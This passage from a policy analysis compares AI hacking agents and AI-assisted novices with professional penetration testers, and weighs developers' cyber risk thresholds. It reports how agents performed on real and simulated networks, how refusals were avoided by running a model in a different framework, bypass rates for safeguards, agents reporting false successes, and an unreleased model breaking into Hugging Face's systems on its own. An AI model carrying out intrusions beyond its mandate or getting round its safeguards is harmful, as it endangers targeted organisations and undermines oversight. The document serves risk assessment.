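- install it and give it the tools and network connection it needs
- choose a target, and get as far into it as the agent was when the test began
- notice when the agent has stalled or reported a false success, and put it right
- keep it working despite safeguards that make it refuse

Let A be the agent's success rate when it works alone, and q the share of novices who manage all five. If the other novices do no better than they would without AI, then:

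**N₁ = qA + (1 − q)N₀**

Suppose the agent succeeds 85% of the time, professionals 70% and unassisted novices 10%. If 90% of novices manage each of the five steps, and the steps are independent, 59% manage all five, and novices with the agent succeed about 54% of the time (N₁). That is 16 points below the professionals, even though the agent alone is 15 points above them. For novices with the agent to match the professionals, q, the share who manage all five steps, would have to be (P₀ − N₀) ÷ (A − N₀) = 60/75, or 80%. About 96% of novices would have to manage each step.

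The formula assumes that novices who get the agent running neither help nor harm its work afterward, but in practice they could do either.

### Ten professionals and an agent on a university network

Lin and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests, on the live computer science networks of a large university. The networks had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through a VPN. The researchers recruited ten professionals through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations, and selected them with a questionnaire. The professionals and the agents used the same Kali Linux virtual machine and had login details with a student's permissions.

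The researchers' published instructions don't forbid the professionals from using AI, so the professionals may not count as unassisted. If some of them used it and benefited, the group would have scored lower without it.

The researchers tested several existing agents and built their own, called ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one AI model acts as a supervisor, keeps a list of tasks and starts sub-agents to carry them out. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, the "mixed version", rotated the supervisor role among five models from three companies and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

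Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for difficulty. The researchers rated how hard each weakness was to detect and to exploit. Participants who exploited a weakness earned the sum of both ratings, while those who only confirmed that it existed earned the detection rating minus a fifth of the exploitation rating. For example, a critical weakness (8 points) rated 2 for detection and 5 for exploitation was worth 15 points to a participant who exploited it and 9 to one who only confirmed it.

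| | Total score | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | 95.2 | 9 | 82% |
| Average of the ten professionals | 61.2 | 6.9 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 53.2 | 6 | 55% |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 | 57% |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |
| CyAgent (a simpler research agent) with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 4 | 80% |

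The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings, so its high rank doesn't depend on how the researchers combined the scores. Its exact rank does depend on their decision not to penalize invalid findings. The mixed version submitted two and the professional just behind it submitted none, so a penalty of more than 2.6 points each would have swapped their places.

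The scoring may have disadvantaged some of the professionals. Lin and colleagues told them to work as they normally would and give a client the best value, but told the agents to "find, exploit, and log" everything. A client might have been happiest with the report from one professional who found 13 valid weaknesses with the highest combined severity of anyone. That person came fourth because of a low difficulty score, which implies that they confirmed most of the weaknesses without exploiting them.

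With only ten professionals, the 95% interval for P₀ runs from about 41 to 82 points. The mixed version scored above that range, and the GPT-5 version scored inside it. The size of the mixed version's lead also depends on the reference group. The four professionals who rated their overall hacking skill at 8 out of 10 averaged 84 points, while the six who rated themselves 6 or 7 averaged 46. The mixed version's lead is 34 points over all ten professionals, but 11 over the four who rated themselves 8.

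### Whether people and agents had equal time

Officially, ARTEMIS and the professionals each had ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten. The professionals could spread their work over four days. Lin and colleagues asked them for at least ten hours but elsewhere describe ten hours as the maximum, so the time they actually worked may have varied. The top-scoring professional also did a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine, and this extra time may explain part of their lead over ARTEMIS.

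ARTEMIS had more labour than a professional working the same ten hours, because it ran an average of 2.82 sub-agents at once, with a peak of eight. Its ten hours therefore contained about 28 hours of sub-agent work. People can run scans in the background, but they can only think about one target at a time. One strong professional noted a promising server early on and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent on anything promising. Clock time is the right measure for a defender who has to react before the attacker finishes, but it is not an equal basis for comparing skill.

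Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks. The professionals submitted findings throughout their time, so a longer test would probably have raised their scores. It might have raised ARTEMIS's score too, but it would not have helped the simpler agents, because Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours.

### What the agent cost

Lin and colleagues' abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 throughout and came seventh. The version that came second used a mix of models and cost $59 an hour.

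Assuming the agents' hourly cost was constant, ten hours of the GPT-5 version cost about $182, or $30 per valid finding. The mixed version cost about $590, or $66 per finding. Ten hours of the average professional at $60 an hour would cost $600, or $87 per finding. The mixed version, which did better than the GPT-5 version, was therefore modestly cheaper per finding than the average professional.

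Both cost figures are incomplete. The professionals' $60 an hour is an average salary divided by working hours, without an employer's overheads. The agents' figure covers only the AI models, not the researcher who watched them at all times or the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network. A legitimate tester would need to pay for some of that supervision, but a criminal who doesn't mind breaking things could skip it.

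### What the agent missed, and whether a novice could help

Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows machine through a web page. The AI agent ARTEMIS, which works mainly through text commands, had trouble with the graphical page. It reported some minor faults in the page and moved on. A novice could have helped here, since opening a page and seeing somebody else's desktop takes no hacking skill.

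A novice might also have caught some of the false alarms. ARTEMIS reported failed logins as successful because the server sent it back to the login page with a code that normally means success. Anyone looking at a browser would have seen the login form again.

Using text commands was sometimes an advantage. Modern browsers would not load one old server's page, so no professional got into that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line.

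Correcting other omissions would have required an expert. Lin and colleagues tested the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, allowing up to two hours for each weakness at each of five hint levels. It found the right weakness in 7 of 12 attempts with high, medium or low hints, but in only 1 of 8 when given just background information or the machine's name. The numbers are small, but they suggest that ARTEMIS could exploit these weaknesses but mostly failed to notice them. Because professionals can tell an agent where to look and novices usually can't, an agent that matches professionals when it works alone may gain more from a professional's help than from a novice's.

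The novice also has to choose the right software. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent. On the Cybench hacking challenges, it solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. The framework around the model apparently matters much more in a long attack on a large network than in a short exercise. Claude Code refused the task, although the same model ran in ARTEMIS without any refusals. Lin and colleagues have published ARTEMIS's code, so a novice would not have to build it but would have to know to choose it.

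### How far one network can take the argument

One agent run outscored nine of ten professionals. If those ten were a random sample, the true share of such professionals who would score below that run could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. This range doesn't account for variation between runs. Lin and colleagues ran each version once, and another run could have scored higher or lower. They acknowledge that their samples are too small for adequately powered statistical tests.

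The comparison used only one network, and it was unusual. Most of its machines ran Unix-type systems, which suit an agent that works through text commands. A company with mainly Windows machines and graphical tools might have suited the professionals better. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which favors testers whose activity is easiest to detect. The researchers also designed a second version of ARTEMIS's framework after studying how one of the professionals had attacked the same network. If that version took part in the comparison, it had a small advantage that it wouldn't have on other networks.

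The study is good evidence that an agent built from 2025 models could compete with working penetration testers on at least one real network. It doesn't show how often agents beat professionals in general, and it provides little evidence about novices, because computer scientists built and ran the agent.

### XBOW and the spread among professionals

*XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reports an earlier comparison by XBOW, a company that sells an automated penetration tester. De Moor is its founder and chief executive, so he had an obvious interest in the result, and the models of 2024 are long out of date. The test is still useful for what it shows about the human testers.

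XBOW paid penetration testing firms to write 104 new website challenges, so that neither people nor AI could have seen the answers. It then hired five testers from leading firms: one principal (the most senior), one staff-level tester, two seniors and one junior. They had 40 hours to solve as many as they could. The principal, who had over 20 years' experience, solved 85% and the staff-level tester solved 59%. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes.

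The principal alone solved 88 challenges, and the other four people raised the total only to 91 (87.5%). The AI would have tied in a study that recruited only the principal, but won by 26 points in one that recruited only the staff-level tester.

Some of that spread may reflect differences in speed, since forty hours for 104 challenges is about 23 minutes each. A careful tester might have solved more with another week. The principal and XBOW's system tied overall, but the principal did better on the hardest challenges and the system beat everyone on the easy and medium ones, so a different mix of tasks would have broken the tie.

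Outside the company's own test, the system later reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws, after reporting 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW, credited its use of ordinary software rather than a language model to check whether each finding was real. If a program can reliably reject false findings, a novice running the agent needs less skill to know when it has succeeded.

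### RAND's challenges a second time

The RAND re-test comes closer to a novice's situation because the researchers deliberately left their own knowledge out of the prompts. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it solved every challenge in under an hour. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same.

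That conclusion is plausible, but RAND's own researchers operated the agent and dealt with hung processes, and they knew that the challenges were solvable. A novice who has never seen a hacking tool run can't easily tell a hung process from a slow scan, and might wait for hours or interrupt a scan that was about to succeed. Experienced people also handled the installation, set up the connection to the target and decided whether to keep going. In the formula's terms, the re-test shows that A is close to 100% on these challenges but doesn't measure q.

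Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a warning about real systems that haven't been fully repaired after a break-in. It also skews the time and cost measurements, because a model that starts from a half-finished attack will look faster and cheaper than it is. Resetting every machine between runs would prevent this. The main result is unlikely to be overturned, since some model had to do the earlier steps first and the total cost was still under $20.

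The findings on safeguards are harder to generalise. Claude Code refused to attack the university network in Lin and colleagues' test but solved RAND's exercises in the re-test. The re-test used newer models, and an exercise with a hidden flag may look more innocent than a list of a university's addresses. A criminal with a real target could therefore meet refusals that did not occur in the re-test.

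### Simulated company networks in 2026

Most of the challenges in the RAND trial were less demanding than a full attack on a company. The UK's AI Security Institute uses larger simulations, and its 2026 results show how quickly the performance of AI agents has changed.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution to "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

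The institute estimates that the whole attack would take human experts about 20 hours. This indicates the attack's scale but, like the institute's difficulty labels, doesn't show what share of professionals would succeed. Repetition also favours the agent. Someone who runs it five times, with a 30% chance of success each time, has an 83% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, as nobody would on this undefended range. The model also began with access to the network and had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

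By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. The Last Ones simulates a weakly defended network with a route in for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

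| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 74% on this range. Lin and colleagues use a rate of $60 an hour for a professional, so $168 would pay for less than three hours' work.

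According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching during the test, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an evaluation of three models, with no human group. The range took five months to build, but that doesn't show how long a professional would need to break into it, and the 20-hour estimate is for the easier range. Still, a professional group can't score above 100%. Unless the set-up error or the lack of defenders explains the result, GPT-6.2 Astra is at least close to professional level at completing this kind of attack, whatever P₀ turns out to be. The model and professionals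 could still differ in speed, stealth and how they act against a live opponent.

Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, and solved none in the top category, "Elite". The model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which is another sign that human labels don't reliably rank difficulty for AI. Its failure on the Elite challenges suggests that the best human specialists may still be better at finding new flaws, though only a test of those specialists could confirm it.

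### How much the operator still matters

These results leave little doubt that A is now high for many kinds of attack. Less is known about q, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers indirect evidence from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, so users don't need to be programmers to get working code from the agent. But people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Hacking may well be similar. A novice can state a goal like "get into this network", but a professional knows which network is worth attacking and which of the agent's suggestions to pursue.

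Because the sessions weren't an experiment, experts and novices may give Claude different work, and the data leave out people who could not install Claude Code.

A poor operator could even make things worse. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Hack The Box found lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box attributes this partly to limited oversight. But AI also helped some weaker teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed. Those challenges probably took longer, which could raise the teams' average time even if AI slowed nobody down.

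Safeguards may be the largest obstacle for a novice who uses a commercial product. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. But a complete attack takes much more than one answer, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account, since OpenAI applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. The tests presumably include tricks that most novices wouldn't think of. Downloadable models avoid account monitoring, but they are less capable and harder to install.

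Researchers could measure q directly, at much lower cost than a full trial with professionals. They could give novices a laptop, an account and a goal on an unfamiliar range, leave them to install and run the agent, and compare their success rate with the same agent's under a fixed script. If 32 of 40 novices succeeded, the 95% interval would be roughly 80% ± 12 points. Recording where the other eight failed would show whether they lacked something a video tutorial could teach, such as how to install the agent, or something that takes experience, such as recognising a false success.

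## Whether matching a professional is a sound threshold for risk decisions

If a trial showed that novices with an AI agent match professional penetration testers, the AI's developer would still have to decide whether to hold the model back, release it with stronger safeguards or carry on as before. Large AI developers have published rules for such decisions. Most of these rules rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model needs stronger protection.

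### What the developers' thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at a larger scale, either by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical if, with the right tools and no human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and turn them into working exploits for many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

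Neither level compares the AI with a person, although OpenAI makes such comparisons for other risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches High in AI self-improvement if it is as useful to OpenAI's researchers as a strong mid-career engineer. The difference between biology and hacking makes sense, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself but usually needs a person to do laboratory work.

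OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, has three cyber tiers. Tier 3 matches Critical. Tier 2 resembles High, but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". A small organisation could be a gang of experienced criminals, so Tier 2 isn't a novice threshold either.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition does not specify who the attacker is or how much of the work the AI does.

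Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic handles legal requirements, such as California's, in separate documents. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its cyber capabilities, although the policy did not require this.

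| Threshold | Mentions novices or experts? | Mentions autonomous attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No | Yes, as one way to qualify |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | No, but mentions small organisations | Yes, as one way to qualify |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | No | No |

Of the thresholds in these documents, Anthropic's for new chemical and biological weapons comes closest to expert-equivalence. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic could have written a similar rule for hacking, with a professional penetration tester in place of the specialist.

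OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved no malicious user. Comparing novices with professionals can't detect this kind of danger, so matching a professional could only be a threshold for misuse.

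### The case for expert-equivalence

Expert-equivalence is easier to understand and test than the existing thresholds. A minister or board member may struggle to say whether a model "removes bottlenecks", but can picture a novice doing a trained professional's work. Google's threshold depends on future harm, which nobody can observe before a release, whereas a trial can measure how assisted novices and professionals perform.

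The second advantage of expert-equivalence is that it sets an absolute level. A threshold based on uplift alone can miss a growing danger, because uplift shrinks when the control group improves. Suppose novices in one trial score 10% without AI and 28% with it. In a second trial a few years later, they score 45% and 55%, because ordinary software and search engines have improved. The uplift has fallen from 18 points to 10, but assisted novices score nearly twice as high as before. If professionals score 60% in both trials and the margin for equivalence is 10 points, assisted novices fail the expert-equivalence test in the first trial and pass it in the second.

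Matching a professional is an absolute threshold, so it does not show how much risk one new model adds. If a freely downloadable model already brings novices up to professional level, a second model that does the same adds little danger. Google therefore considers which capabilities other public models already offer. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant risks from its models even when their marginal contribution is small. Both approaches are reasonable, but they need different evidence. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing novices who have the new model with novices who have existing ones, and a professional group adds nothing to that comparison.

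A third argument is that people already know something about what professionals can do. Lin and colleagues' ten testers, for example, averaged about seven valid weaknesses on a university network. If assisted novices matched them on similar networks, a university could form an idea of what to expect from an unskilled attacker using AI, though only a rough one because penetration testers stop before doing damage.

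### Whether testers resemble the attackers who matter

One objection is that penetration testers are not the attackers people worry about. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a scale of attackers that runs from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber capabilities. A lone tester falls somewhere between these two levels.

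A defender of the threshold can reply that the professionals only need to represent a level of skill. A criminal gang without anyone that skilled has to recruit someone, and AI that replaces the recruit removes this obstacle. The argument holds as long as nobody treats the result as evidence about state hackers.

The reply is weaker when the threshold is meant to prevent the worst harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a typical successful attack cost its victim $1 million, even $100 billion in damage would take 100,000 successful attacks. One more person with a tester's skills is very unlikely to cause that. Helping novices match professionals matters at this scale mainly because it could create a very large number of capable attackers, or because one of them might hit an unusually important target. OpenAI's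 governance framework sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which a skilled individual could conceivably reach.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Another objection is that breaking into a test network shows only part of what a crime requires. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, found that AI evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglect how attackers avoid detection, disguise their software and keep their access. Criminals also need servers that investigators can't trace to them, a way to turn access into money, and the will to commit the crime.

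These omissions make the absolute danger look larger than it is, but they don't necessarily distort the relative effect of AI. Suppose an attacker has to break in, avoid detection and collect a ransom. In the laboratory, AI raises a novice's chance of breaking in from 10% to 60%. The chance of avoiding detection is 30% and the chance of collecting the money is 20%, with or without AI. If the three steps are independent, the novice's overall chance rises from 0.6% to 3.6%. That is far below 60%, but it is the same sixfold increase as in the laboratory.

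The comparison with professionals is less robust. If novices and professionals both break in 60% of the time but professionals avoid detection twice as often, a laboratory test of break-ins alone would miss a twofold difference in completed crimes. The comparison could also underestimate novices, because a penetration tester may not know how to launder a ransom, and an AI might help a novice do it. Researchers can add detection software to a range, but they can't ethically ask participants to launder money, so they have to rely on investigations of real crimes for steps like that.

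Professional penetration testers' record of good behaviour is a poor guide to what novices would do with the same skills. People with a penetration tester's skills can earn a good living legally, which probably keeps many of them away from crime. Novices who gain those skills from an AI may have no such job to lose.

### A standard that moves

The professional level will shift as testers come to rely on AI, which most firms in CREST's survey already use. If the threshold is what professionals can do with the tools they have at the time, novices could become steadily more dangerous without ever reaching it, because professionals would improve too.

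Developers can deal with this by using a baseline from a set year, as they already do for other risks. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A hacking threshold could similarly use the results of unassisted professionals tested in 2026. Later studies could then give the same tasks to new groups of novices, as long as the tasks stayed secret.

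Fixing the date keeps the professional standard from changing, but defences can still change. Suppose an attacker with the skills of a 2026 professional can break into 40% of company networks today. If defenders use AI to repair their systems, the same attacker might get into only 10% in 2029. Novices who matched the 2026 professionals would then be a quarter as dangerous as the threshold implied. If defenders fell behind, the threshold would understate the danger. Researchers could detect either change by testing a few people on both the original range and one that reflects current defences.

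### Results that age and agents that arrive first

The results of a trial that takes a year to plan and run may apply only to models that nobody uses any more. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and that a newer OpenAI model scored 76% in November. RAND's trial, which included GPT-5, ran from September 2025 to January 2026, so the state of the art had changed greatly before the last participants finished.

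This is a serious problem for negative results but much less so for positive ones. Novices who match professionals with a 2025 model will probably do so with a better model from 2026, unless it refuses more of their requests. But if they fall short with the 2025 model, they may still match professionals with the next one. OpenAI similarly treats a single measurement in its own tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that relies on a negative trial should therefore state when the result expires, for example when a model with clearly higher scores on cyber tests comes out.

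Agents make the timing worse. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The GAMBiT researchers needed about eight months to run three experiments with 61 skilled participants. A trial of that length, begun on 7 August, would not have produced a result before the release.

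A human trial can still be useful after an agent has passed the threshold, because it can show how well the safeguards and practical obstacles hold novices back. It can't determine whether the model is capable of the attack.

### How the threshold can react too late

These objections all concern the quality of the evidence. More fundamentally, whether AI-assisted novices match professionals could be the wrong thing to measure, even if researchers measured it perfectly.

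Suppose 10,000 people in the world can already mount a particular attack, and another million would be willing to but lack the skill. If a new AI system gives 3% of that million the ability and does nothing for the rest, it adds 30,000 capable attackers, bringing the total to 40,000.

In a trial of this attack, none of the unassisted novices succeed, compared with 3% of the assisted novices and perhaps 70% of the professionals. The assisted novices trail the professionals by 67 percentage points, which is more than any reasonable margin would allow. AI has closed only about 4% of the gap between unassisted novices and professionals. A developer that restricted a model only once assisted novices matched professionals would release this one, even though it had quadrupled the number of potential attackers.

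The trial might not detect the fourfold increase. If the researchers tested 99 assisted novices and none succeeded, the true share who can succeed could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), enough to produce that increase. To rule out a share of 1%, which would double the pool, they would need to test 299 novices without a single success.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that a million people are willing. If only one in a hundred of them would commit the crime, AI adds 300 attackers and the pool grows by 3%. A hacking trial can estimate the share of novices who gain an ability, but not how many people would use it. Someone who thinks would-be criminals mostly lack skill will therefore find the same trial much more alarming than someone who thinks very few people want to commit crimes.

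### How it can react too early

The same threshold can exaggerate the risk AI adds when the tasks are easy. Suppose the attack is to log in to devices that still have their factory passwords. Assisted novices match professionals, with both succeeding 95% of the time, but unassisted novices already succeed 90% of the time. Of the million willing people, 900,000 could therefore carry out the attack without AI. Including the 10,000 existing attackers, AI raises the total from 910,000 to 960,000.

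| | Hard attack | Easy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success of unassisted novices | 0% | 90% |
| Success of assisted novices | 3% | 95% |
| Success of professionals | 70% | 95% |
| Do assisted novices match professionals? | No | Yes |
| Growth in the number of capable attackers | 300% | About 5% |

Checking that professionals clearly outperform unassisted novices would catch this mistake, since their lead is only 5 points. But a task can separate the groups well and still be harmless. Professionals might be far better than novices at breaking into an old web server that few organisations still use. If AI closed that gap, novices would genuinely match professionals on the task, but with little effect on the outside world.

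Reacting too early does harm. Before Astra's release, OpenAI expected its safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate defensive work. A developer that blocks security requests because novices have matched professionals at trivial tasks makes work harder for the people who repair vulnerable systems, while barely hindering criminals.

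### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and harm

Quantitative risk models include the factors that a comparison of skill leaves out. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk from a type of attack as a product of four factors:

**Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success**

The invented figures below continue the hard-attack example. In them, the newcomers are less active, less successful and less ambitious than the people who could already carry out the attack.

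| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers without AI | 10,000 | 5 | 20% | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Newcomers with AI | 30,000 | 2 | 10% | $20,000 | $120 million |
| Existing attackers, if AI doubles their attempts | 10,000 | 10 | 20% | $50,000 | $1 billion |

Although the pool quadruples, the newcomers raise annual harm by only 24%. They would raise it by 300% if they attacked as often, succeeded as often and did as much harm each time as the existing attackers. The size of the pool is therefore an incomplete measure too.

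The last row shows that if AI lets existing attackers work twice as fast, it adds $500 million a year, more than four times what the newcomers add. A trial of novices would not measure any of this increase. Expert-equivalence does not cover people who are already skilled, so a developer that uses it as its only threshold assumes that the main danger comes from beginners.

Murray and colleagues found that, in their models, AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. They modeled nine types of attack, split each into steps, and used threat reports and past cases to estimate the harm without AI. They then estimated how AI would change each factor from its scores on two sets of hacking tasks. The AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase.

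The inputs are weak, however. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine types of attack. To produce estimates at a larger scale, Murray and colleagues experimented with using language models as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The language models often predicted much less uplift than the human experts did in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

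The human experts also disagreed much more about those three factors than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no limit. Even so, the disagreement suggests that even a careful hacking trial would improve the part of the calculation that is already least uncertain. Interviews with offenders, police records and data on attempted attacks might reduce the uncertainty more for the same money.

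### Which steps AI makes cheaper

Another approach is to identify which parts of an attack are hardest and whether AI makes them easier. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that difficulty has long limited advanced attacks to skilled and well-funded groups, and that the main danger of AI is a sudden drop in that difficulty. They include the time, effort and knowledge a step requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.

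The researchers' method resembles the way economists measure inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods, but with a basket of typical attacks. They used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence team, to select seven representative types of attack. They looked for the stages where attackers tend to get stuck and wrote 50 new challenges to test AI at different stages.

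How much time AI saves depends on which stage of an attack it speeds up. Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 400 hours: 10 to study the target, 300 to find a flaw and write an exploit, and 90 for everything after the break-in. AI that makes the first stage ten times as fast saves 9 hours, or about 2% of the total. The same speedup in the second stage saves 270 hours, or about two-thirds of the total. Of the remaining 130 hours, 90 come after the break-in, so further progress on exploits would save little, and defenders would do best to concentrate on detecting intruders who are already inside.

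Novices are usually held back by a lack of knowledge rather than time. A novice who doesn't know how to write an exploit won't manage it in 300 hours or in 3,000. Researchers can find such obstacles in a trial by recording the step at which each participant stops. Suppose most assisted novices break in but can't move to a second machine, while most professionals can. The novices would not meet the expert-equivalence threshold, but researchers would learn which skill to watch for next in new models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also advises companies to look for the bottlenecks where AI could help an attacker most.

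This method is limited because lower costs don't translate directly into more crime. If an attack becomes 67% cheaper, criminals might triple their attempts, or make the same number and keep the savings. The analysis is therefore more useful for choosing defences than for estimating how much total harm will rise.

### Thresholds for agents

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are mostly thresholds for agents. They are quicker to test than expert-equivalence because testing them doesn't require novices or professionals to take part. OpenAI began its assessment of Astra with benchmarks, including one on which the model scored 100% at turning known flaws into exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously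 unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file.

Meeting the Critical threshold is stronger evidence about dangerous software than any score from a group of novices. Few penetration testers could meet it, so it is probably well above ordinary professional level. A developer that had only this threshold would therefore react long after novices with an agent had caught up with typical professionals. The High threshold is closer to the level of an expert, and a developer that takes it seriously may not need a separate threshold for agents that match professionals.

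Agent thresholds still require judgement. OpenAI doesn't define how many systems count as "many" or what makes a target "reasonably hardened". Assessors could reasonably disagree about both, but would have much less room to disagree about a margin of 15 points. An agent that fails a test alone may also succeed with a little human help. OpenAI addresses some of this uncertainty by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, which is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm.

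### Which decisions the evidence can support

A developer has to make several decisions about a model, and no single kind of evidence suits them all.

| Evidence | A decision it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Whether to secure or pause development, and whether to restrict access at release | How many people could misuse the agent |
| Uplift trial with novices | Whether a product gives novices abilities they would otherwise lack | How dangerous those abilities are |
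| Comparison with professionals | Whether safeguards should treat an unskilled user as a capable attacker | How many people would attack, and how much harm they would do |
| Analysis of costs and bottlenecks | Which requests to monitor and which defences to strengthen | The total size of the risk |
| Quantitative risk model | Which types of attack and which unknowns deserve more attention | Whether the risk is above or below an exact limit |

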